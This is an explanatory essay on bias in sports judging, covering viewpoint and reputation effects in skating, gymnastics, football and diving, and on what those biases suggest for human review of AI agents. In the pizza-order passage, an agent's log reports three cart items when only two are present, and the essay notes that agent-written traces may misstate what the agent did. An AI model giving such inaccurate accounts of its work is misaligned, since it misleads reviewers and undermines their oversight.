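# What judged sports reveal about viewpoint and reputation bias in human evaluation of AI agents

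## How are performances judged in sport, and how do people judge AI agents?

In gymnastics, figure skating, ski jumping and several other sports, results depend at least partly on scores from trained judges. Several judges score the same performance and the federations keep the scores, which makes these sports unusually good for studying human error. If one of nine judges scores a routine far higher than the rest, researchers can see it, and they can use scores from thousands of routines to work out whether the difference was chance or part of a pattern.

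People now make similar judgments about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A reviewer has to decide whether the agent did the task properly, often from a log, a few screenshots or a summary. Nine people rarely review the same piece of work, so reviewers' errors are harder to measure than judges' errors. Reviewers may make some of the same errors as sports judges, but other errors may depend on conditions found only in sport, such as a judge's fixed seat beside the balance beam.

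### One free skate

On 19 February 2026 the American skater Alysa Liu won Olympic gold in Milan. Her free skate, the longer of the event's two programmes, earned 150.20 points. The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, publishes the numbers behind such totals, and its *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) lists all of hers.

Three technical officials and a separate group of judges assessed Liu's skate at the same time. The technical officials identified each jump, its number of rotations, and the difficulty level of each spin. According to the ISU's *Figure Skating Rules*, these officials come from different countries, have slow-motion replay, and settle disagreements by majority. Every recognised element has a base value in a table that the ISU publishes each year, so when the technical officials identify an element, they also fix its difficulty, without any input from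 the judges.

The judges mark quality. Those who mark the same performance form a panel. A mark is one judge's number for a performance or, as in figure skating, for one part of it. Each judge gives every element a grade of execution, a whole number from −5 to +5. The judge also marks the whole programme for composition, presentation and skating skills, each on a scale that runs up to 10 in quarter points. The ISU has since tightened its limits on grades of execution, as Golden Skate's *ISU Tightens GOE rules and Refines Judging Criteria for 2026–27 Season* reports, but the system is the same.

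Liu's sixth element was a flying camel spin with a base value of 2.80. The nine judges gave it grades of 4, 4, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2. The computer drops one highest and one lowest grade and averages the other seven (a trimmed mean), which gives 2.86. Each point of that average was worth 0.28 points on this spin, a tenth of the base value, so the judges' grades added 0.80 and the spin earned 3.60.

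The judges disagreed about that spin, but all nine gave +3 to the triple Salchow three elements earlier. The usual measure of such disagreement is the within-performance spread, the standard deviation of the marks that different judges give the same performance. It was zero for the Salchow and about one grade for the spin.

Applying the same procedure to all twelve elements gave 77.74 points. The three programme marks averaged 8.96, 9.32 and 8.86 after trimming, and their sum, multiplied by a set factor of 2.67, came to 72.46. Liu had no deductions, so the two parts add up to 150.20. This total, which combines the panel's marks, is the score.

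Scoring difficulty separately from quality affected the result that night. The judges rated Kaori Sakamoto of Japan's skating higher than Liu's. Sakamoto's grades of execution added 16.68 points against Liu's 14.80, and her programme marks were worth 74.84 against 72.46. But the base values of Liu's elements were worth 6.79 points more, so Sakamoto came second in the free skate with 147.67.

According to Milano Cortina 2026's *Results Book* (2026), officials draw nine of thirteen judges for the opening programme of an individual event, 45 minutes before it starts. The other four automatically judge the free skate, and a second draw fills the remaining five places. The judges' countries are often public. For one women's free skate, ISU's *Panel of Judges* lists judges from Estonia, China, Belgium, Canada, Japan, France, Germany, the United States and Finland. With little more than such a list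 and the marks, a researcher can test whether judges favour skaters from their own country.

Gymnastics divides judging in a similar way. The International Gymnastics Federation's men's rulebook, *Code of Points 2025-2028* (2024), puts nine judges on the panel at the Olympics and World Championships. Two judges score difficulty. They evaluate the exercise separately, may then discuss it, and agree on one score, which combines credit for the hardest elements (0.10 to 1.00 each), the connections between elements and the required types of element. The other seven judge execution and may not consult anyone. Each adds up deductions for faults, in tenths of a point. Officials average the middle three of the seven totals, subtract the result from 10 and add the difficulty score.

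Two other details in the rulebook affect how far anyone can trust the marks. Execution judges sit either around the apparatus or in a straight line beside it, so they don't all have the same view. Members of the federation's technical committee also work out their own "control scores", which they use to evaluate the judges.

### One pizza order

The nearest thing to Liu's score sheet for an agent task is a small case in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched people use Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that works in a web browser. One instruction was to add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the shopping cart.

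The person types an instruction, and the agent drafts a plan that the person can edit before the agent starts. As the agent works through the plan, a text log describes each action and summarizes each group of actions. The interface shows a live view of the browser next to the log and stores screenshots at regular intervals. The person can take over the browser at any point, and the agent has to stop for approval before any step that cannot be undone. At the end, the interface shows a "final answer" with a short account of the process, and the person decides whether the job is done.

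One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed this, but the cart held only two.

A trace is the record of an agent's steps that a reviewer sees, and its contents vary considerably between products. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and identified a step-by-step display of reasoning, plans and actions as one of the main design patterns. They point out that too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user. Some records also have deliberate gaps. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, normally takes regular screenshots, but on sensitive pages such as a bank's it stops and requires the user to watch instead. This protects privacy, but it leaves anyone who reviews the task afterwards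 without screenshots of those pages.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of 63 public documents about agents, found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces and 23 partly described them. But even a full list of an agent's actions, including the tools it used, does not establish who authorised them or whether anybody checked the results.

The person ordering the pizza had two different jobs, and it is worth keeping them apart, because the errors need not be the same.

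Reviewers approve steps while the agent works. They see a proposed action, such as a payment, with whatever context the interface supplies, and answer yes or no, which changes what the agent does next. They may be in the middle of other work when the request comes, since people like to leave an agent running and do something else.

After the agent finishes, a reviewer checks whether the result is right, using the final result and perhaps the trace. The reviewer can in principle inspect the work directly, by opening the cart or running the program, and ignore the agent's account of it. But many participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concentrated on the final answer and went further only if something looked odd.

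Evaluators rate or compare outputs more often than users do. A developer shows them one output to grade, or two to choose between, and uses the verdicts to train a model or to rank several. The evaluators may not have wanted the task done themselves. Of the three ways of judging agents, this is the closest to judging sport, because the verdict is a number or a placing, several people can judge the same output, and a name may be attached to the output.

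How much of each job the user does depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and drew on a scale of five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user who approves steps has a chance to stop a mistake, while one who only observes can mostly just check the work afterwards.

### What goes into a mark

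A simple model covers both settings:

mark = true quality + shared error + individual error + noise

True quality is the mark a judge would give if they saw everything and applied the standard perfectly. For a gymnast, it is the number the rulebook assigns to the exercise as performed, which a control score is meant to estimate. For the pizza order, it is whether the cart holds what the person asked for.

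Shared error occurs when all the judges on a panel err in the same direction. If a famous champion's name leads every judge to see a cleaner landing than there was, all the marks go up together and show no sign of disagreement. In the pizza case, ten reviewers reading only the log would all have counted three items.

Individual error is specific to one judge and tends to recur. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) reports that a judge's general tendency to mark high or low is usually below 0.02 points but reaches 0.2 for a few. When reviewing an agent's work, one participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent had returned five of six relevant recipes and thought that was probably good enough, but a stricter reviewer would have failed the same list.

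Noise is the remaining part, which would change if the same judge could mark the same performance again. For example, a gymnastics judge may catch a bent knee in one routine and miss one in the next. In another Magentic-UI task, about aquarium tickets, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one participant noticed only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

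The model needs a small adjustment for approvals, because they are yes or no. The "mark" is best treated as the reviewer's private estimate of how good the step is, and the reviewer approves the step if that estimate passes some threshold.

Heiniger and Mercier used a more detailed version of this equation on about 106,000 marks for some 16,400 gymnastics routines. They modelled each mark as the sum of the routine's quality, the judge's general tendency to mark high or low, an adjustment for judging a compatriot, another for judging a compatriot's close rival, and random error. They also found that the size of the error varied with the quality of the routine. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of the judging error was 0.31 points for routines worth about 7.0 and 0.09 for routines worth about 9.5. A bias of 0.1 points is therefore well within the normal error for a weak routine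 but larger than the normal error for an excellent one.

Heiniger and Mercier did not have the control scores, so they used the median of the panel's marks as a stand-in for true quality. This is sensible when the errors belong to individuals, because one biased judge barely moves a median. It cannot detect an error that the whole panel makes. Subtract one judge's mark from another's for the same routine, and the model gives:

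mark A − mark B = (individual error A − individual error B) + (noise A − noise B)

When judges score the same performance side by side, its true quality cancels out of the differences between their marks, which makes these comparisons useful to researchers. Any error the judges share cancels out too. If nine judges agree, they may all be right or all be wrong in the same way, and researchers can't tell which from the marks alone. They need evidence from outside the panel, such as a slow video review or, for a shopping agent, a check of what is actually in the cart.

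The same kind of error can be individual to one judge or shared by the panel. A viewpoint error is a wrong mark caused by what the judge could or could not see. It is individual if one judge's seat hides the gymnast's feet, and shared if all the judges sit on the same side or all the reviewers of an agent get the same incomplete trace. Reputation bias is a change in the mark caused by what the judge already believes about the performer. It is probably largely shared, because everyone on the panel has heard of the champion. National bias is a change in the mark caused by the nationalities of the judge and the athlete. It is mostly individual, because few of the judges come from any one athlete's country.

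### How far the comparison goes

The record of judged sport is useful for three reasons. The judges are trained experts, so their errors are not just those of beginners. Several judges mark the same performance, which allows the subtraction described above. Researchers also know the judges' affiliations, so they can test for favouritism without guessing at motives. The parallel with AI agents is fairly close when several evaluators mark the same output and know whose product it is.

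The comparison between sport and AI agents is weaker in almost every other respect. Sport has a detailed rulebook fixed in advance, whereas people who use agents often decide what they want as they go. Several participants in the Magentic-UI study changed what they wanted once they had seen the menu, so what counted as a good result changed during the task. Skating judges can also check a replay, which is a recording of the event, but much of an agent's trace is text that the agent wrote, and it may be wrong about what the agent did.

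Liu performed for about four minutes in front of a full set of officials and a crowd, and there was nothing more to judge once the music stopped. By contrast, an agent may work for hours. Staufer and colleagues note that browser agents can run in the background, start when triggered by an event, and carry out transactions directly. An order placed or a file deleted this way takes effect even if nobody opens the trace.

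## Does where a judge sits change the mark?

Gymnastics judges sit in different places, so they see the same routine from different angles. In controlled experiments, viewing position changes what judges report, even experienced ones. It is harder to say how much it changes real scores, because most of the precise measurements come from photographs and video clips.

A judge can make three kinds of error that have nothing to do with favouritism. The view may distort a shape, so that a slightly sloping arm looks steep. It may hide a fault, as when the gymnast's body blocks the judge's view of the feet. Or the judge may miss a visible fault while attending to something else. A better seat helps prevent the first two errors but does little to prevent the third.

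### The cross on rings

The cross is a strength hold in men's gymnastics in which the gymnast supports himself between two hanging rings with his arms stretched out horizontally to the sides. If his arms slope, the judges deduct points according to the angle.

From directly in front, the slope looks as steep as it is. Now suppose the judge moves round towards the gymnast's side by an angle φ, stays level with the rings, and is far enough away for perspective not to matter. The arm points partly towards the judge or away, so its sideways extent, as the judge sees it, shrinks by a factor of cos φ. This is foreshortening. The arm's vertical extent doesn't shrink. An arm with a true slope θ therefore seems to have a steeper slope θ′:

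tan θ′ = tan θ ÷ cos φ

Take an arm that is 10° off horizontal and a judge who sits 45° round from the front. The tangent of 10° is 0.176 and the cosine of 45° is 0.707. Dividing one by the other gives 0.249, which is the tangent of 14°. A judge who took the picture at face value would report 14°. The same formula gives the other values here:

| Judge's position, measured from the front | 10° slope looks like | 20° slope looks like |
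|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10° | 20° |
| 30° | 12° | 23° |
| 45° | 14° | 27° |
| 60° | 19° | 36° |
| 75° | 34° | 55° |

The formula doesn't work at 90°, where the arm points straight at the judge. The judge can't see the arm's slope, only a small difference in height between hand and shoulder.

Under these assumptions, a slope can look too steep but never too shallow, and a level arm looks level from every seat except directly side-on. Real judges usually look up at the rings, which adds to the distortion. To a judge who sits 45° round from the front and looks up at 10°, level arms seem to tilt by about 10°, with the nearer hand higher.

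A judge could in principle correct for this distortion with trigonometry, since neither the seat nor the rings move much, but a two-second hold leaves no time for the calculation. Human vision makes a rough correction of its own, called shape constancy, which is why a dinner plate still looks round from across the table. This correction gets harder as the object turns away from the viewer. In *The perception of rotated shapes* (Massaro, 1973), people judged circular objects rotated in depth, and they made more errors and took longer to answer correctly as the rotation increased.

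Plessner and Schallies (2005), in *Judging the cross on rings*, tested whether judging experience prevents viewpoint bias. They used photographs of athletes holding a cross, taken at the same instant from different positions so that only the viewpoint changed. Forty gymnastics judges and forty laypeople estimated how many degrees the arms were from horizontal. Half of the participants also had to judge how long each picture stayed on the screen, which varied, to take up some of their attention.

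The judges did much better than the laypeople overall. The extra task affected the laypeople's estimates but not the judges', which suggests that experienced judges read these angles without much conscious effort. But the judges' error rate rose as the camera moved away from the front.

Photographs may exaggerate the problem, because they lack the depth information that a judge in the arena gets from seeing with two eyes and watching the gymnast move into the hold. But the judge also has to watch the rest of the routine.

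A smaller experiment suggests that the front is not the best place to sit in every respect. *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross* (Dallas, Mavidis and Chairopoulou, 2011) tested an upside-down version of the hold. Sixteen Greek judges viewed photographs of eight gymnasts, taken from 0°, 45° and 90°, on a computer screen. Each photograph appeared three times in random order, so the researchers could measure precision (whether a judge gives the same answer again) separately from accuracy (whether the answer is right). Judges were most precise at 45°, and when the arms were 16° to 30° off horizontal. Accuracy depended on the viewing angle, the slope of the arms, and the combination of the two.

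Foreshortening may explain why 45° did well, if 0° was the view from the front. Small differences in slope look about 1.4 times as large at 45°, so judges may find it easier to assess them the same way each time. That would make their scores more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. This explanation is a guess, and the result itself might not replicate, since it comes from only 16 judges and eight gymnasts.

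Errors of a few degrees matter because rulebooks divide angles into ranges, each with its own deduction. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) gives an example in a newsletter for men's gymnastics, *MAG NLT#03* (2025). In a swinging element called a felge, a gymnast who finishes up to 45° below horizontal gets a small deduction, and one who finishes lower gets a medium one. By the formula above, a body 40° below horizontal looks just over 45° below to a judge sitting 35° away from the square-on view. A judge who doesn't correct for the angle would therefore give a medium deduction instead of a small one.

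### The assistant referee's line of sight

Offside calls in football provide clearer evidence from the field. Unlike a score, an offside call is a yes-or-no decision by one assistant referee, and it isn't averaged with anyone else's. An attacker is offside if they are closer to the goal than the last defender, excluding the goalkeeper, when a teammate passes the ball. The assistant referee runs along the touchline and tries to stay level with that defender.

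Assistant referees in football get roughly a fifth to a quarter of offside calls wrong. *Errors in judging 'offside' in football* (Oudejans, Verheijen and colleagues, 2000) points to "optical trickery" in the assistant referee's view as an explanation.

The assistant referee's position determines the direction of the error. Suppose the assistant has run one metre too far towards the goal, the defender is 20 metres away across the pitch, and an attacker is 30 metres away. The assistant's line of sight through the defender slants away from the goal, and at 30 metres it is half a metre further from the goal than the defender. An attacker on that line is onside by half a metre but looks level. An attacker slightly further forward is still onside but looks offside, so the assistant wrongly raises the flag.

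The error reverses when the attacker is only 10 metres away, between the assistant and the defender. An attacker half a metre offside then looks level, and the assistant lets play continue. Both errors reverse if the assistant is a metre behind the defender instead of a metre ahead. So anyone who knows where the three people stood can predict which team the mistake will favour.

Offside errors probably have a second cause besides the assistant referee's position. In the flash-lag effect, people tend to see a moving object as further along its path than it was when a brief event, such as a flash of light, occurred. If the pass works like the flash, a running attacker will look too far forward and assistants will flag too often, wherever they stand. Gilis, Helsen and colleagues, in *Interpretation and application of the offside law by expert assistant referees* (2009), tested international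 and Belgian national assistants on the pitch, with computer animations and with match footage. Their results supported the flash-lag explanation. Both explanations can be true, but perfect positioning would fix only the errors that come from the viewing angle.

### When two different marks are both right

In dressage, a rider guides a horse through a set series of movements and judges mark each one out of 10. At major competitions five judges sit around the arena, three along one short end and one halfway down each long side. A judge at the end can see whether the horse comes down the centre line straight, while a judge at the side has a better view of the length of its steps.

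In equestrian freestyle competitions, how far a judge's ranking departs from the panel's depends partly on where the judge sits. An article in the magazine EQ Life argues that two judges can give the same movement a 5 and an 8 and both be right about what they could see from their seats. It says judges should mark only what they see and not worry about being higher or lower than the others, although the two side judges should roughly agree because they have much the same view.

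The dressage argument treats the 5 and the 8 as two parts of a description, and the score is good because it combines them. This differs from the simple model of a true quality plus errors, in which the two marks are attempts at one number and at least one of them is wrong. The dressage argument is reasonable for faults that are visible from only one place, but averaging understates those faults. If only one of five judges can see a fault, and the marks are 5, 8, 8, 8 and 8, the average is 7.4. The fault lowers the score by 0.6 points, when it would have lowered it by 3 if all five judges had seen it. A rule that dropped the lowest mark would discard the mark from the only judge who had a clear view.

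A judge who was careless, or who disliked the rider, can also say that the movement looked like a 5 from the side. That excuse is hard to check. As a thought experiment, the article suggests putting a camera at each judge's position and having fresh judges mark the footage from that camera alone. If those watching the side camera also give a 5, the seat explains the mark.

Sports also differ in what judges should do when they can't see something properly. In riding, "If you can't see it, it's not there," according to the EQ Life article, so the rider loses no marks for a fault that is out of sight. Men's gymnastics used to favor the athlete too, with a rulebook that told judges to give the gymnast the benefit of the doubt about difficulty. According to FIG's newsletter, that often produced inaccurate scores, and the judges who assess difficulty should now refuse credit when in doubt and let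 the coach ask for a review. A blocked view can therefore lower a gymnast's score.

### Looking without seeing

A judge with a perfect view can still miss a fault. *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics* (2015) recorded the eye movements of 30 judges, ten each at international, national and novice level, as they judged two videos of a five-gymnast routine by the Greek national team. All the judges watched the same footage, so where they sat could not explain differences between the groups.

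All three groups missed most of the true errors. The best international judges reported about 40% of them. Judging five gymnasts moving at once, often with apparatus in the air, is among the hardest judging tasks, so we can't assume the figure applies to a single athlete on the beam.

The eye-tracking showed that novices spent more time than the other judges looking at the video, and more time with their gaze fixed on the errors they detected, yet the international judges found more errors. Only the national judges used fixation, a steady look at one spot, efficiently to detect errors. The international judges probably relied on another strategy, perhaps peripheral vision or knowing from experience which moments tend to go wrong, but the experiment did not establish which. Where a judge looks is only a rough guide to what the judge has noticed.

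Missed faults also affect scores differently from misread angles. Suppose a routine has 20 faults worth 0.1 points each, and every judge notices 40% of them and invents none. The correct deduction is 2.0 points, but each judge takes off about 0.8. Adding more judges leaves the average at about 0.8, because averaging cannot remove an error they all share. Pooling the judges' lists of faults would work better than averaging their totals. If their misses were independent, four judges would together find about 87% of the faults. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some faults are hard for every judge to notice.

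Paolo Pizzocari, a former international figure skating judge, blames the same kind of overload for many errors in his sport. He argues in Reuters' *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies* (2026) that officials must assess dozens of criteria within seconds and so end up judging by intuition.

### More seats, more practice, more video

Spreading judges around the apparatus is the oldest remedy. It works best against hidden faults, because when the gymnast's body blocks one judge's view, another judge can still see the fault. It helps less with distortion. If three judges view a 10° slope from 0°, 45° and 60° and report the angle as it appears to them, they report 10°, 14° and 19°. The average is more than 14° because every oblique view exaggerates the slope, so the errors don't cancel out. Real judges partly correct for this, and some may overcorrect, so a real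 panel could be more accurate than this calculation suggests.

Dallas and colleagues recommend training in which judges estimate an angle and are then told the true one. That seems sensible, since judges rarely find this out at a competition. But the judges who viewed the rings photographs were already experienced, and viewpoint still affected their judgments.

Video replay gives judges a second look and sometimes another angle. Skating's technical officials use it routinely, but gymnastics restricts it. FIG's *Appendix to the Code of Points 2025-2028* (2026) allows replay mainly when a coach has lodged an inquiry or the scoring system has blocked a score, with exceptions for senior officials and a few special cases. The stated aims are to prevent "abusive and excessive use and video judging" and to keep the competition on schedule.

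Replays can catch only some viewpoint errors, because the system blocks an execution score only if two judges on the panel are more than 2.00 points apart. Smaller differences have to stand, even when they are large, as in the rulebook's example of a panel that gives 7.9, 8.1, 8.8, 7.8 and 8.0. The third judge's seat may have hidden faults that the other four could see, but nobody will check. If the whole panel had the same poor view, the marks would agree and nothing would trigger a review.

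When officials review a decision, they quite often change it. Gymnasts can earn a bonus for "sticking" a landing, which means landing without moving their feet. Even raising the heels or toes to keep balance loses the bonus. At the 2025 Junior World Championships, according to FIG's newsletter, judges awarded the bonus 108 times in 843 exercises. Coaches and gymnasts' teams requested 22 reviews, and ten of those changed the score. That proportion can't be applied to the other landings, because people request reviews when they already suspect a mistake.

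### What slow motion adds

A replay can also introduce its own errors. Jochim Spitz, Werner Helsen and colleagues at the University of Leuven tested this with 88 elite football referees, as BioMed Central's *When real-time looks more benign* (2018) describes. The referees watched clips of 60 real tackles from European matches. Each clip had a normal-speed version and a slow-motion version, which lasted three and twelve seconds on average. Two professional referees had agreed beforehand on the right decision for each tackle: a yellow card for 36, a red card for 18 and no card for six.

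Slow motion did not significantly improve the referees' accuracy in deciding whether there had been a foul, but it made their punishments harsher. Eurasia Review's *Slow Motion Playback Makes Football Referees Harsher* reports that they were right 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at normal speed. For tackles that deserved a yellow card, 20% of referees gave a red after watching in slow motion, compared with 10% at normal speed, according to The Irish News' *Do slow motion replays increase a footballer's chances of a red card* (2017).

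The likely reason is that slow motion stretches time. A player who had half a second to pull out of a tackle seems to have had two, so the foul looks more deliberate. Spitz did find that slow motion improved accuracy in one situation, corner kicks, where many players move at once. That fits the idea that slow motion helps when there is too much to watch but can mislead viewers about a player's intent.

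A later study by George Mather and colleagues casts doubt on the direction of the effect. They also showed referees 60 clips, and the University of Lincoln reports that slow motion made yellow-card offences look less serious and red-card offences more serious, which would help referees tell the two apart. The studies disagree about yellow-card fouls, so it is too strong to say that slow motion generally makes referees harsher. In both studies, though, playback speed changed how referees judged the same tackle.

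Gymnastics and skating judges don't have to decide whether a bent knee was deliberate, so this error may not affect them much. But they also judge rhythm and flow, which would be odd to do at quarter speed.

### Cameras that measure

Camera systems are meant to replace a judge's estimate of an angle with a measurement. A single camera has the same problem as a single judge, because it records a flat picture. A system with several cameras in known positions can combine their pictures to calculate the position of each part of the body in three dimensions, so the measured angle no longer depends on where a judge sits.

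Figure skating has been moving towards this. By February 2026, according to Reuters, the ISU had spent two years testing six cameras around the rink that measure jump rotation, height, distance and spin positions. The cameras were meant to help technical officials decide whether a skater had completed a jump's rotation. The timing company Omega ran a separate system of 14 cameras at that month's Olympics, but according to Axios' *AI could help judge Olympic figure skating* (2026), its data went to broadcasters, not judges.

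In May, ISU's *Balancing Tradition and Innovation* (2026) announced that judges would have computer vision to support them "next season", and that it might gradually become part of formal scoring. The federation's president was more cautious at its June congress. According to Slater's *ISU Congress 2026* (2026), he said that the ISU was exploring technologies that could support officiating, and that there would be no major structural changes to the rules before 2030.

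Gymnastics started earlier. *Computerised gymnastics judging scoring* (Allen, Fenton and Parry) reports that FIG and the technology company Fujitsu began working together in 2017 and first used their computerised judging system at the 2019 World Championships. By the 2023 championships it covered every apparatus, although Government Technology notes that judges could consult it only for inquiries and blocked scores.

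Measuring an angle also requires officials to define it exactly. A human judge can work with "legs straight", but a computer needs the limit and the moment at which to apply it. For one double forward somersault, FIG's newsletter specifies that the gymnast's knees may bend by up to 45° until his back is horizontal during the second somersault, and the Fujitsu system contains the detailed definition.

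The current rules give the cameras more influence over difficulty scores than over execution scores. Under FIG's 2026 appendix, senior officials may intervene when the system finds a possible error in a difficulty score. They may intervene in an execution score only if the score is impossible, such as a 9.2 for a routine with a one-point fall, or if the judges' scores are far enough apart to trigger the block. A deduction therefore stands even if the panel misjudged the angle of a gymnast's arms by a few degrees.

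## Do judges give better marks to performers with a reputation?

Judges often favour performers they know or expect to be good. In skating and gymnastics experiments, judges marked the same performance differently depending on what they already believed about the athlete. Real competitions are harder to interpret, because athletes usually become famous by performing well. The most precise field evidence comes from baseball, where cameras show what the umpire should have called. There, established stars have an advantage of about two percentage points in the rate of mistaken calls.

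### The same skater, known and unknown

In 2004, Leanne Findlay and Diane Ste-Marie isolated the effect of reputation on Canadian figure skaters' results by comparing judges who knew a skater with judges who didn't. *The Issue of Unconscious Bias in Referee Decisions*, a paper on rugby league refereeing, reports that the skaters placed higher with judges who knew of their good reputation.

Skating judges at that time gave each programme two marks, one for technical merit and one for artistic merit. Reputation raised the technical marks but did not significantly change the artistic marks, and *Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* describes the result as a bias in technical judgment. The difference is surprising, since artistry would seem to leave more room for favouritism than jumps and spins. Judges who knew the skater identified much the same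 elements and deductions as judges who did not.

*The name game*, a University of Ottawa thesis on the same question, divides judging into encoding, when the judge perceives the elements and any errors, and evaluation, when the judge decides what the performance was worth. Findlay and Ste-Marie's results suggest that reputation mainly affected evaluation, with judges noticing the same faults but thinking better of a known performer's programme. If so, checking a judge's list of faults would not expose the bias.

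Skating has since replaced the two marks with the system that produced Alysa Liu's score. Judges still grade quality, so the same bias is still possible, but we can't tell from the 2004 experiment how much of it remains.

### First on the team or fifth

Gymnastics judges can form an expectation of a gymnast without knowing his name. Teams traditionally send out their weakest gymnast first and their best last, according to Sports Illustrated's *A gymnastics critic says the later you perform the better you score* (1984). Judges can therefore infer from a gymnast's place in the line-up how good his coach thinks he is.

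John Scheer of the University of Nebraska tested whether this affects marks. Using the 1973 Big Eight meet, an American college competition, he made two versions of the event that differed in whether a gymnast appeared first or fourth on the team. Nationally certified judges gave a significant advantage to whoever appeared fourth, as Tran (2004) reports in *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"*.

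Plessner (1999), in *Expectation biases in gymnastics judging*, looked for the source of the advantage by having 48 judges mark videotaped routines from a men's team competition. The same routines appeared either first or fifth in the team's order. Position affected the marks only at some levels of difficulty of the judging task. The effect came partly from mental shortcuts in reaching a mark and partly from errors in encoding single elements, so team order changed what judges thought they had seen. Reputation apparently did not do this in the skating experiment. The difference in sport or in cue could explain the different results.

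Judges may instead hold points back early because a nearly perfect mark for the first gymnast leaves little room if someone better comes along. Don Peters, the American head coach at the 1984 Olympics, told Tran that judges do this. Fasold et al. (2015) argue in *A theory based intervention* that this habit, which they call calibration, could account for Plessner's result without any effect of expected quality. In an earlier experiment, *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people judged the same gymnastics routine. About half expected it to be the only one, and they were more willing to give an extreme mark than those who expected a series.

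Both explanations predict that a good routine will get a lower mark if it comes first, so an experiment that changes the position of only good routines can't distinguish between them. Testing bad routines could, because a judge who expects the first gymnast to be weak should mark a bad routine even lower, whereas a judge who is avoiding extreme marks should mark it too generously. The encoding errors Plessner found suggest that expectation is at least part of the explanation, because keeping points in reserve shouldn't affect whether a judge sees a bent leg.

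### A fault the judge has forgotten

A judge's past experience of an athlete can affect the judge's decisions even when the judge doesn't remember it. Ste-Marie showed 15 judges a video of gymnastics moves and asked whether each contained a form error. A second video repeated some of the moves with the opposite form. For example, a gymnast who had bent her legs now kept them straight. Judges were more likely to report a non-existent error if the earlier version had contained a real one.

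According to Tran, the judges did not recall judging the move before, so they could hardly have corrected for the bias. In later experiments, Ste-Marie brought judges back after a day and even a week, and found the same bias. A mistake in qualifying, or perhaps the warm-up, might therefore lower a gymnast's score in the final. Ste-Marie suggested moving judges to a different event during multi-day competitions. Tran describes these biases as very minor, but Paul Hamm won the 2004 Olympic all-around title by only 0.012 points.

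In competition, familiarity seems to be associated with higher marks. Mitsuhashi and Min (2017), in *Interim Rank Biases of Subjective Performance Evaluation in Contests*, analysed 884 free skates by 155 skaters. On average, the judges on a panel had marked the same skater about twice before. Each additional past encounter was associated with about 0.7 more points on the artistic mark, which averaged 60, even after adjusting for the skater's experience and technical score. But judges most often meet the skaters who keep qualifying for major events, and those skaters may really be more artistic.

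### Good names and good performances

Most evidence from competitions can't separate the effect of reputation from the effect of better performance. *Let Them Be the Judge of That* (Wolframm, 2023) analysed 510 scores that judges gave at seven top-level dressage events. World ranking alone accounted for about a third of the variation in the scores. Wolframm treats the influence of ranking as a bias, but highly ranked riders and horses presumably perform better, so ranking would correlate strongly with scores even if the judges were perfectly fair. The analysis had no separate measure of performance.

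In *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?*, Courty gets around this in figure skating with regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of an arbitrary boundary. Suppose 24 skaters perform the free skate in four groups of six, arranged by their results in the opening programme, with the leaders last. The skaters in sixth and seventh place may be only a few hundredths of a point apart, so on average they should be about equally good, but only the sixth skates with the leaders. If marks in the free skate rise gradually with the earlier result and then jump at the boundary, ability can't easily explain the jump.

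Courty finds that judges systematically rely on earlier results, despite explicit instructions not to. The distortion is greater when the start order gives only a coarse signal of those results, such as which group a skater was in. This makes sense if judges treat the sixth-placed skater as one of the leaders, even though the seventh was close behind.

The boundary changes more than the judges' expectations, though. The sixth-placed skater also performs later and may warm up with better skaters, which could change her confidence. Judges may also give high marks more freely near the end of an event. A jump in marks at the boundary could reflect all of these effects, so it is strong evidence that a skater's group affects her marks but weaker evidence about why.

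Mitsuhashi and Min had a similar difficulty. They predicted that judges would give lower marks to skaters who had a rival close behind them after the opening programme, because the judges would expect those skaters to perform worse under pressure. Artistic marks were slightly lower in that situation, but so were technical scores, and Mitsuhashi and Min acknowledge that the pressure may have affected both the skaters and the judges.

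Another approach is to compare results that depend on judges with results that don't. Waguespack and Salomon (2016), in *Quality, Subjectivity, and Sustained Superior Performance at the Olympic Games*, found that a country's past success predicts its current success in all sports, but predicts it better where judges or referees can influence the outcome. The data covered 208 countries and 42 sports between 1896 and 2008 (NYU Stern, *In the Olympics, Success Breeds Success*). Judged sports may differ from races in other ways, such as how long a country takes to develop good coaching. Waguespack and Salomon therefore also looked within boxing, where a country's record predicted judges' decisions better than it predicted knockouts.

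The boxing comparison has a weakness. One lucky punch can end a fight, and if knockouts involve more luck than wins on points, past success will predict knockouts less well even when the judges are fair. The study is also about countries, so judges' favouritism towards famous teams and towards their own compatriots may both contribute to the pattern.

### The claim about diving

There is much less evidence of reputation bias in diving than in figure skating, although researchers sometimes list both as sports where it has been reported, as *Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* does.

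*Judgement and Ranking* (Osório, 2016) recalculated the scores of 12 divers in the men's three-metre springboard event at the 2000 Olympics, using a formula that gives less weight to marks far from the panel's average. The top five divers gained a little, the next five lost a little, and the last two gained. The largest change was 2.61 points on a score of more than 600. Osório says the pattern might reflect a tendency to favour the leading divers, but adds that the data needed to test this statistically are not easily available. The formula also can't detect an error that all seven judges share.

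More data alone would not solve this. *Sources of Bias in One-Meter Diving Competitions*, by McGee, Downey and Berg, uses scores for 39,105 dives by teenagers in the United States and estimates each diver's ability from the judges' own marks at different meets. This method can detect whether a diver's marks change from one round to another, but it can't detect a constant reputation bias. If a diver's name adds half a point to every mark, it also adds half a point to the estimate of ability, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the bias.

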